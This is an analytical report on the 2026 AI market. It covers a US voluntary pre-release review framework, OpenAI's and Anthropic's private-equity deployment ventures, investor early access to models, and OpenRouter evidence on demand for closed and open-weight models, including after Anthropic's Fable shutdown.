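The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Sources described its contents to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The review would therefore slow research as well as delay sales for companies that use new models internally to produce training data. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

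Open models are exempt. This is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic took Fable offline in hours. The exemption makes more sense given that most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where a voluntary American review would have little effect. As a result, the rules can delay an American company's closed model while a Chinese competitor publishes whenever it likes.

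The secrecy has caused other problems. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies outside the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know little about. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualify as trusted partners, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was still raising the question of sharing models with them in mid-October, when the framework remained unpublished. Without a public threshold, customers cannot predict which upcoming models the government will want to hold for review.

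CAISI, which tests the models and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

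Government review was still voluntary in mid-November, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and while OpenAI was launching GPT-6.2 Astra. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make it mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway. Fable's customers had no such limit on their wait, because Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". The bill is with House committees.

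## Do investors and partners get better access than other customers?

In March 2026 OpenAI offered private equity firms early access to its newest models if they invested in a new venture, according to Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026). The venture would sell OpenAI's tools to the companies these firms own and send engineers to build the tools into the companies' daily work. OpenAI and Anthropic cited security when they limited their strongest models in the following months, but here OpenAI was using early access to attract money and customers.

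### OpenAI's offer to private equity firms

OpenAI was courting firms such as TPG and Advent International. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters about the early access, and two described a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. A week earlier, sources had described a narrower offer of early access to OpenAI's enterprise tools, according to LexisNexis' copy of Reuters' first report, *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*. That could mean business products such as Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, rather than models that other customers couldn't buy yet.

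Private equity firms influence what their companies spend on software, so one agreement could bring OpenAI hundreds of customers that it would otherwise have to approach one by one. The venture could also take on the high upfront cost of the engineers, which would make OpenAI's accounts look better before it went public.

The investors would hold preferred equity, which pays out before ordinary shares, and leave their money in for five years. If the venture earned less than 17.5% in a year, OpenAI would make up the difference, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*.

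For a firm that invested $100 million, the guarantee is worth $17.5 million a year. If OpenAI pays that out annually, the firm would have $187.5 million after five years, assuming it also gets its stake back. If the return compounds, the firm would have about $224 million (100 × 1.175⁵). It is unclear from the published terms which applies. If the venture earned 10% in a year, OpenAI would owe the firm the remaining $7.5 million. If the venture earned nothing, OpenAI would owe $700 million across $4 billion of outside investment.

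The Next Web argues that the deal gives the firms a financial incentive to push OpenAI's products. The guarantee weakens that incentive, because an investor collects 17.5% even if none of its companies buys anything. The deal also caps profits at an undisclosed level, so extra sales help an investor only when its return is between the guarantee and the cap. An investor's best reason to push the tools is probably that it can sell a more efficient company for a higher price.

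At least two private equity firms turned down both OpenAI's venture and a similar one from Anthropic. Orlando Bravo, managing partner of one of the firms, Thoma Bravo, questioned the ventures' long-term profits. Thoma Bravo is a large owner of software companies, many of which were already using AI tools. Other investors told Reuters that large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without committing capital. If so, early access was worth little unless it covered models that other customers couldn't buy yet.

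### The Deployment Company's final terms

OpenAI launched the venture on 11 May as the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, including investment firms and consultancies. TPG led the group, and Brookfield invested $500 million, according to Verdict's *OpenAI launches DeployCo for enterprise AI deployment*. OpenAI kept control through shares with extra votes, and invested $500 million with an option to add $1 billion.

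The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) both report that the final deal kept the guaranteed return. None of the published accounts of the final terms settles whether investors also kept early access to models. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention early access, but it doesn't mention the guarantee either, so the omission is weak evidence that early access was dropped.

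OpenAI's statement comes closest to describing preferential access where it says the venture's own engineers will "build for where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed". The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* describes this as early access to upcoming capabilities. An engineer who knows that the next model will handle much longer documents can design a client's software for it in advance. The client then benefits on the day of release, but doesn't necessarily get to use the model any sooner.

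One investor, the consultancy Bain & Company (2026), publicly said that its private equity clients and the companies they own would have priority access to its joint work with DeployCo. Bain & Company is separate from Bain Capital, which is also an investor. The priority is for engineers' and consultants' time rather than for models, but it could matter more than priority for models because staff time is limited. DeployCo started with about 150 engineers and specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. OpenAI's own teams place between one and five engineers with each customer. At that rate, 150 people could serve between 30 and 150 customers at once, while DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

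OpenAI has since bought a second firm, Northslope, raising the number of engineers to several hundred. Zhao Ying, in Wallstreetcn's *全力推动企业部署AI* (2026), summarised a Wall Street Journal report that DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and would prioritise companies with long ties to OpenAI. An investor's company that has never used OpenAI's products could therefore wait longer than a long-standing customer with no stake in the venture.

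The Spanish bank BBVA is both a founding partner of DeployCo and an established OpenAI customer. Its staff had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer helped them redesign it, adding AI agents that check the work of other agents. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. But BBVA first worked with OpenAI as an ordinary buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, so its case does not show that investing got the bank better service.

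Investors may also learn things that other customers don't. Axios suggested that the consultancies would gain a deeper understanding of OpenAI's plans, which they could pass on to clients. TPG told its shareholders that its "differentiated access to leading AI companies" gave it "real-time visibility" into how business models were changing. A firm that knows a model will soon do a job cheaply can put off buying software for that job, even if it gets the model on the same day as everyone else. However, TPG's description is a sales pitch to shareholders and doesn't mention early use of models.

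The investors' companies remain free to buy from others. TPG partner David Trujillo said the arrangement was non-exclusive, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. The Next Web, however, described the companies as a "captive" customer base. TPG declined to comment on the guaranteed return. It holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, its chief executive said on an earnings call quoted by Webull.

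### Anthropic's venture without a guarantee

Anthropic announced its own venture a week before DeployCo's launch. Anthropic's venture has $1.5 billion in backing and serves mid-sized businesses such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Anthropic each put in about $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). The rest came from other investors, including Apollo and Sequoia Capital. In July the venture took the name Ode with Anthropic. Its core is Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, according to *Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman Introduce Ode with Anthropic* (Investing News Network, 2026).

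Reuters' sources said Anthropic offered no guaranteed return and sold investors common equity, which has no priority over other shares. After five years, a $100 million investment in Ode would be worth $50 million if Ode had lost half its value, $100 million if its value had not changed, and $300 million if it had tripled. The same investment in DeployCo would be worth at least $187.5 million, but might be worth less than $300 million because of the cap. Ode's investors therefore have a stronger reason to bring it customers.

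Anthropic could probably offer less because it already led in sales to businesses. OpenAI had to catch up, and its guarantee also persuaded investors to back a company that was losing money.

The announcements of Anthropic's venture do not promise investors early access to models, though customers would get engineers with close links to the company. Blackstone (2026) said these engineers would coordinate with Anthropic's research and product teams so that clients' systems could improve as the models did. The first customers were to include independent businesses as well as companies the investors own. Goldman Sachs backed both ventures, which suggests it was not counting on exclusive treatment from either developer.

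### Shareholders that are also suppliers and early users

Four large technology companies that own part of Anthropic were also founding members of Project Glasswing, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview two months before the public could buy a model that capable. Fortune (2026) names all four among Anthropic's backers. The figures for Amazon and Google, and for Anthropic's spending commitments, come from Anthropic's October IPO filing, as described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

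| Company | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic buys from it | Sells Claude? | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more promised | Computing power, at least $110 billion through 2036 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | About $23 billion, with $20 billion more promised | Computing power, at least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | Computing power, at least $44.9 billion | Yes | Yes |
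| Nvidia | Agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion | Chips, often through cloud companies | No | Yes, as open weights |

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia would probably have qualified for Glasswing without investing in Anthropic, though their access looks like favouritism. Anthropic's test was how much harm an attack on a company's code could do. Microsoft makes Windows, Google makes Chrome and Android, Amazon runs the largest cloud service and Nvidia makes the chips behind most AI. Apple and the Linux Foundation got into Glasswing on the same day, and Fortune doesn't name either among Anthropic's backers.

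The public list of Glasswing members shows that shareholders got early access to Mythos, but not that they got it because they owned shares. Stronger evidence of favouritism would be a shareholder that got access without running important software, or a comparable company that Anthropic turned down for not owning shares. Outsiders cannot check for either, because Anthropic did not name most of the members.

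OpenAI says that a purchase or contract "alone" does not guarantee access to Daybreak, so a business relationship could still be a factor. This rule applies only to Daybreak, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI from showing ordinary new models to its investors first.

### When ownership has affected access

OpenAI has given early access to its investors and to companies it has invested in. Microsoft, which had already invested billions in OpenAI, launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that Bing had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks. OpenAI also let some companies with no such investment ties build on GPT-4 before its release, including the payments company Stripe and the language-teaching company Duolingo.

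When OpenAI announced a start-up fund in 2021, it promised the companies it backed early access to future systems as well as money. This is the clearest documented link between ownership and early access, although in this case the AI company invested in its customers rather than the reverse.

A customer can also lose access because of who owns it or plans to buy it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly buying. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf's users regained full access to Claude. Anthropic was also short of computing power at the time, but access returned after the buyer changed, which suggests that ownership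 mattered a great deal.

### How early access could shift demand

Suppose a DeployCo investor owns one of two competing delivery companies. OpenAI gives that company a new model eight weeks before general release, and the company's engineers use the time to automate route planning. The rival can wait eight weeks for the same model or immediately buy one from Anthropic or Google.

If the rival waits, OpenAI only makes the sale a little later. But if the rival builds its system around another company's model, OpenAI may lose the customer for years, because changing models takes work, carries risk and can reduce quality. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Reuters that changing supplier becomes much harder once a company has built a customised model into its systems. Early access therefore helps a seller most when it goes to customers who would otherwise have chosen a competitor. It may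 cost the seller money if those customers would have bought anyway and the companies left waiting go elsewhere.

Getting a model a few weeks early is also less valuable if most companies take months to put it to use. Trujillo said that many managers in TPG's companies were still testing tools and working out what they cost. An engineer who can help them use an existing model is probably more valuable to them than early access to a new one. The two ventures' announcements focus on this kind of help.

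The 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor are also a small group. They would make up at most 0.2% of the more than one million businesses that OpenAI says have adopted its products. They may account for a much larger share of spending, since private equity firms often own big companies. But neither OpenAI nor its investors have published what these companies spend, or whether they adopted new models sooner than similar companies with other owners. Without that comparison, it is only a reasonable guess that early access affects demand.

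There are better figures on how much partners help to sell a model. The cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The share was 48% in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Customers can buy Claude there through an account they already have, and the cloud company takes a fee. This growth is evidence that a convenient place to buy is valuable, but not that early access to a model is.

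### Conflicts of interest and competition authorities

Companies left out of Glasswing complained that Anthropic was favouring large, established firms. Anthropic warned in its filing that relying on a few cloud companies "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". These companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and they could give their own models better placement or cheaper computing power. Amazon, a shareholder, also hurt Anthropic in June by reporting the Fable jailbreak.

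Competition authorities examined these relationships before the 2026 restrictions. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that rivals lack, and make it harder for AI developers to change cloud suppliers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships and decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Both authorities focused mainly on the cloud companies' influence over AI developers, and neither ruled on whether a developer may give its investors a model before other customers.

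Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its ties to the cloud companies had drawn antitrust scrutiny. Critics have also called the investments "circular deals" because the companies that invest in Anthropic get much of the money back as payment for computing power. That criticism is about how the industry finances itself and would apply even if every customer got new models on the same day.

OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Its prospectus would probably have to disclose a guarantee that could cost $700 million a year, and it might also show whether DeployCo's investors were promised early access to new models.

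## How do developers choose between closed and open models?

Most customers choose among the models on general sale, without early access or an investor's terms. In mid-2025, most of their usage went to closed models that cost at least six times as much as open ones. A year later, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled less than a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Economists studied the earlier period closely, but there is much less research on the change that followed.

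### The price gap in 2025

Nagle and Yue collected daily data on OpenRouter's models from May to September 2025 and matched them with benchmark scores. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. Over the summer, they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 average for open models. Averaged week by week over the whole period, the gap was about sixfold. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in an estimated $2.7 million through the platform, while models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-model developer that week, brought in $76,000.

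The difference in quality was much smaller. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, the best open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed one on this test, compared with 13 weeks a year later.

Average prices can mislead because the closed models developers use may be better as well as more expensive. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same measured quality. Using 152 models, they estimated how price varied with a model's score on an index of eight benchmarks and with whether its weights were public. At the same score, open models were 85% to 91% cheaper, depending on what else the estimate included. If a closed model cost $2 per million input tokens, an open model with the same score would typically have cost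 17 to 30 cents. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and again puts the gap at about 90%.

Nagle and Yue also looked for closed models that had an open alternative with a higher score and a lower price. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more. Moving all such usage to the better open model would have cut average prices by about 70%. They estimated the whole market at $35.1 billion in 2025 and the possible saving at $24.8 billion.

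The $24.8 billion figure leaves out the cost of switching, according to an MIT Sloan article. It also assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical. Customers could have achieved some of the saving without open models, by moving to a newer, cheaper closed one. The figure is best understood as what customers gave up for benefits that benchmarks don't measure, or because they didn't know about the alternatives.

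Three studies of OpenRouter found that closed models kept a clear majority in 2025, but they disagree about the exact shares. Nagle and Yue found that open models had between 15% and 30% of tokens from May to September. Demirer and colleagues report that the open share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December, but the 45% peak is doubtful because they also write that the share stayed below 30%. *State of AI* puts the open share at about a third in late 2025.

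### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers react to price changes. It is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, so an elasticity of −2 means a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%. If the elasticity is between 0 and −1, a price cut lowers the seller's revenue, because the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price.

Suppose a seller handles 100 million tokens a day at $1 per million, earning $100 a day, and then cuts its price by 10%, to 90 cents. Its new daily volume is 100 million tokens multiplied by 0.9 raised to the power of the elasticity. The table applies this formula to estimates from Demirer and colleagues, *State of AI*, and Lisk's 2026 student thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*.

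| Study | Elasticity | What it compares | Tokens a day after the cut | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | −1.11 | Hosts selling the same open model | 112.4 million | $101 |
| Lisk | −0.78 | Groups of similar models from one company | 108.6 million | $98 |
| *State of AI* | −0.05 to −0.07 | Different models at different prices | About 100.6 million | $91 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. *State of AI* plots each model's price against its use and finds almost no relationship. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' simplest calculation had the same problem and gave an elasticity of −0.55, which became −1.08 when they accounted for differences between models. Their preferred figure of −1.11 comes from comparing hosts of the same model on the same day,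 so model quality can't explain the differences in use. The weak relationship in *State of AI* is therefore poor evidence that developers ignore prices.

The higher figure partly reflects OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts by default, so it overstates how much customers themselves react to price. It also covers only open models, because different sellers charge nearly the same price for a closed model. It shows that customers who want DeepSeek look for a cheap host, but it doesn't measure how many Claude customers would switch to DeepSeek.

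Lisk comes closer to answering that question, using weekly data on 53 models from 11 companies between August 2025 and February 2026. Prices of individual models barely moved, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, 20 in all, whose prices could change as customers moved between the models in them. Lisk estimated that if a typical closed product became 10% more expensive, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3%, and use of an open one by less than 0.1%. Customers were about 15 times more responsive to price changes within the open or closed group than across the two groups.

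The ratio is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49. It also depends on the market size Lisk assumed. The main calculation treats OpenRouter as half of the possible demand, and Lisk's model gave impossible results when that share was lowered to a third. The model has only two groups, open and closed, so it can't show whether customers divide the market in other ways, such as by task or price.

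Even a precise ratio would be of little help in predicting what happens when a much better open model appears, because Lisk measured reactions to modest price changes over six months. Within five months of the end of that period, most of OpenRouter's traffic had moved to models other than the leading laboratories' closed ones.

### Whether new models take users from rivals

Fradkin, in *Demand for LLMs*, followed the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model released earlier that month, soon had more traffic than any of the rivals Fradkin compared it with, but use of those rivals did not fall when it arrived. Fradkin concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced an older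 Claude model and that Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded the market.

Demirer and colleagues saw a similar expansion in August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. The model gained a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week, partly because the programming tool Roo Code offered it free. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, then perhaps the leading model for programming, continued on its earlier trend.

These studies compare total use before and after a release, without following individual customers. Because OpenRouter was growing quickly, a rival could lose customers to the new model and still show steady traffic. Customers who seemed to expand the market may have previously bought directly from Google or OpenAI. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, since use of Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as much as use of Claude 3.7 rose. Its customers were moving to its newest model rather than looking for a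 cheaper supplier.

Many companies also used one model for nearly all their work. Using firm-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using more than one model still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting with the others.

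Azure offered few widely used models apart from OpenAI's at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would look more loyal than it was. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said in 2026 that large companies used to choose one supplier but "now no one, no one buys only one", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. He may be right about how many suppliers companies sign up with, but his remark doesn't show how they divide their work among them.

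### Why cheaper models attracted so few customers

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons for developers' choices between closed and open models, but their data can't show how much each one matters. They divide the reasons into preferences and information problems. Paying more for a model that suits the work better isn't a waste, but a customer who hasn't heard of a better and cheaper model may be wasting money.

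Benchmarks can miss qualities that developers care about. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on Aider's programming test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most-used model in Cline and Roo Code, two popular programming tools. It may have been better at work the test didn't cover, or the tools may have worked better with it. Fradkin could not distinguish these explanations from brand loyalty.

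Developers also choose different models for different jobs. In late 2025 they used much stronger models for programming than for translation, and paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation but only $0.17 for translation. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. A programmer who has to find and fix a cheap model's mistakes may save nothing by using it, but mistakes matter less to someone who wants an entertaining conversation.

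#### The cost of switching

A company that changes models has to rewrite prompts, repeat its tests and reconnect other software. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much it uses the model. Suppose the work costs $30,000, an invented figure, and the company moves from a closed model at $1.86 per million tokens to an open one at $0.23. A company that uses 1 billion tokens a month saves $1,630 a month, so it needs more than 18 months to recover the cost, and by then it will probably want to change models again. A company that uses 100 billion tokens a month saves $163,000 a month and recovers the cost in less than a week.

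A heavy user's software may be more complicated and cost more to change, but the saving from switching still grows with every token. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Taboga (2026) cites the move in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* as evidence that customers will switch if the saving is large enough.

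Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also argues that customers usually buy more than a model. A programming agent such as Claude Code or Codex manages the model's instructions, runs code, and connects to a company's files and testing systems. A company may spend weeks setting up permissions for these connections. An open model can replace the one inside such a product, but someone still has to supply the rest of the software.

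#### Reliability and trust

Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that makes contractual promises about data, reliability and legal liability. A downloaded model comes with no such promises, but companies can get some of them by using an open model through an established cloud provider. The lack of promises is therefore a stronger objection to running an open model without outside help than to using open models in general.

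Some worries about open models are mistaken. Nagle and Yue met organisations that thought using an open model would reveal their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept requests to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines. Sending data to a Chinese company's own API does carry a risk of foreign access, because Chinese law can require that company to cooperate with state intelligence.

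#### Customers who stay

*State of AI* tracked OpenRouter users grouped by the month they first used a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among users who started later. The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect. Developers try each new model on a job that earlier ones couldn't do and build their software around the first that succeeds.

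Early users may be more committed, however, because they are often people who were waiting for that model. The study can't separate this from lock-in. Some DeepSeek users left and came back after a few months, which suggests they had compared it with other models and could switch without much trouble.

### The change in 2026

Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter at three dates. The four laboratories in the table are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the last column shows the remaining use.

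| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four laboratories' closed models | Their share | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four laboratories' share barely changed in 2025, then fell by 39 percentage points between January and July 2026. Use of their models still rose almost 40-fold over the full 18 months. From January to July 2026 it nearly tripled, but use of all other models grew about 16-fold, so the four laboratories accounted for only about 17% of the growth in that period.

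In the remaining 77% of tokens in July, Taboga counts usage of open models from the four laboratories, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and any closed models from smaller companies, as well as open models from other companies. The July week began four days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, so some of the traffic may have come from developers trying it out.

The news agency AFP reported different figures in July. In its story, carried by Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. AFP left out xAI, which would explain why its January figure is seven points lower than Taboga's. Its figures also stop in June, when the decline was still under way, so the two series are consistent if the shift continued into July, though AFP may also have counted the companies' open models.

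The latest estimate of the open share is less reliable. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, published in September, cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in August 2026. That would fit Taboga's figures, but it covers only business customers, and RedMonk doesn't name the report, so readers can't check it. Chinese models still ranked first on OpenRouter by volume in late November, according to Yicai Global.

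Closed models grew in absolute terms, but their makers may still have lost sales to open models. Without cheap open models, some of the 44.81 trillion other tokens might have gone to Claude or GPT, though many developers would probably have used far fewer tokens at those prices. Taboga's totals don't show how many customers left a closed model and how many were new. New customers choosing open models could explain a fall in closed models' share even if every existing customer stayed.

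One likely cause of the shift is that open models became good enough for more work. RedMonk argues that the models Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2025 were the first to be useful for a much wider range of tasks, and that open models reached the same level between April and August 2026. A developer who needs only that level has little reason to pay more for a stronger model. This explanation fits the timing of the shift, and it suggests that customers in 2025 were paying partly for better quality, not only because switching was difficult.

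A lower price per token does not always bring an equally large saving. Kimi K3 costs 70% less per token than Claude Fable 5 did at launch, but it uses more tokens per answer. A standard set of benchmark tests cost $2,437 to run with K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, a saving of 57%. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Developers who compare only posted prices may misjudge which model is cheapest for their work.

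### Why 23% of tokens can be most of the spending

The four laboratories' smaller share of tokens probably still brings in most of the money. This illustration uses the 2025 average prices from Nagle and Yue, and treats all the other models as if they cost the same as open ones. For every million tokens on the platform, the two groups would earn:

- closed models of the four laboratories: 0.23 × $1.86 = $0.43
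- all other models: 0.77 × $0.23 = $0.18

The total is about 60 cents, and about 71% of it goes to the four laboratories. Under the same method, closed models with 80% of tokens receive 97% of spending, close to the 96% that Nagle and Yue estimated from the data in 2025. At these prices, the four laboratories would still receive half of the spending if their share of tokens fell to 11%.

Prices have changed since 2025, so the true figure could be higher or lower. On Vercel's gateway in June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but under 4% of spending, so they cost at most about a tenth as much per token as closed models. At that ratio, the four laboratories' 23% of OpenRouter tokens would account for about 75% of spending. If the other models instead cost twice as much as in 2025, because more customers chose expensive ones such as Kimi K3, the share would fall to about 55%.

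## Did developers leave when access was cut off?

Cheap open-weight models were already gaining share on OpenRouter before June 2026, so a fall in Anthropic's share that month is not enough to show that losing Claude Fable 5 drove customers away. Customers lost Fable on 12 June and got it back on 1 July. The shutdown comes close to a natural experiment, because customers had no say in it and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Most Fable users seem to have moved to another Claude model, and Anthropic's total sales kept growing.

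### Where Fable's users went

The most direct evidence comes from GitHub, where developers store code and propose changes to it in "pull requests". Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the Claude model that helped write it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used these lines to follow 297 developers who had tried Fable in its first three days.

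While Fable was on sale, 82.3% of the developers' labelled pull requests named it. During the shutdown, 0.9% named Fable and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available. The developers did not slow down either. Counting all pull requests, labelled or not, they opened 4.8 a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the shutdown and 5.2 afterwards.

When access was cut off, developers probably went back to their old habits rather than giving up on Claude. The share of their pull requests with a Claude label fell from 16.5% in Fable's three days to 6.7%, the same as before Fable came out. Of the 253 developers who were active during the shutdown, only 84 opened a labelled pull request. The labels can't show how many people moved to another company's tools, because those tools don't add a Claude label.

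Losing Fable also made little difference to how much of their work got merged. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout, and estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the effect could be zero. Merging is a crude measure of quality, since developers merged 95% of their own pull requests in a sample of 2,019. Still, developers who finish as much work with Opus have little reason to leave Anthropic over Fable.

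### What Anthropic lost on OpenRouter

Token counts on OpenRouter seem to show a larger loss. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which uses the platform's daily data, reports that Anthropic's share of tokens was 19.1% in the week before Fable's launch, 20.7% in launch week, and 17.7% and 17.6% in the next two weeks. By the last of these weeks, the share had fallen 3.1 percentage points from launch week, but 1.5 points from the week before launch.

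| | Starting from the week before launch (2–8 June) | Starting from launch week (9–15 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share at the start | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| Share on 23–29 June | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Loss of share | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Anthropic's tokens at the start | About 4.6 trillion | 5.95 trillion |
| Tokens on 23–29 June | 5.63 trillion | 5.63 trillion |
| Change in tokens | Up about 23% | Down 5% |
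| Shortfall against the starting share | About 0.5 trillion | About 1.0 trillion |

The last row assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have kept its starting share of the 32 trillion tokens the analysis counted in the final week. *Quantitative Analysis* starts from launch week and concludes that Anthropic was shrinking in a growing market. If it had started a week earlier, it would have found Anthropic growing 23% while the platform grew by about a third.

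Both weeks are imperfect baselines. Launch week includes people who were only trying Fable out, many of whom would soon have stopped, and its last three days fell after the shutdown. The week before launch came soon after the release of Opus 4.8 on 28 May, which may have raised Anthropic's share. But it is the better baseline for judging whether customers left, because Fable was unavailable both then and after the episode.

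Companies whose models stayed online lost share too. Between the first and last of these weeks, DeepSeek fell from 28.9% to 22.1% and Google from 10.5% to 7.3%. Both drops are larger than Anthropic's 1.5 points, and the shutdown can't explain either of them.

The shares also may not be comparable from week to week. In each of the first two weeks, the shares of seven companies add up to almost exactly 100%, which leaves nothing for Alibaba, xAI or Moonshot AI, although OpenRouter offered their models. In the last week, the same seven and Z.ai add up to 95%. The total probably included more models later in the month, which would lower every company's share. Anthropic's share of the seven companies' total was 19.1%, 20.7%, 19.2% and 19.9% in the four weeks. This leaves out customers who moved to Z.ai's GLM models, but it shows that Anthropic held its position against its other large rivals.

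Other counts of Anthropic's share are lower and show hardly any change. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) gives it 12.3% of tokens in mid-April, and OhmyNews' *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026) gives 12% to 13% in early July. The 17.6% figure is probably higher because it was counted differently. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 6 trillion tokens a day in mid-June, or 42 trillion a week. Anthropic's 5.63 trillion would be 13% of that.

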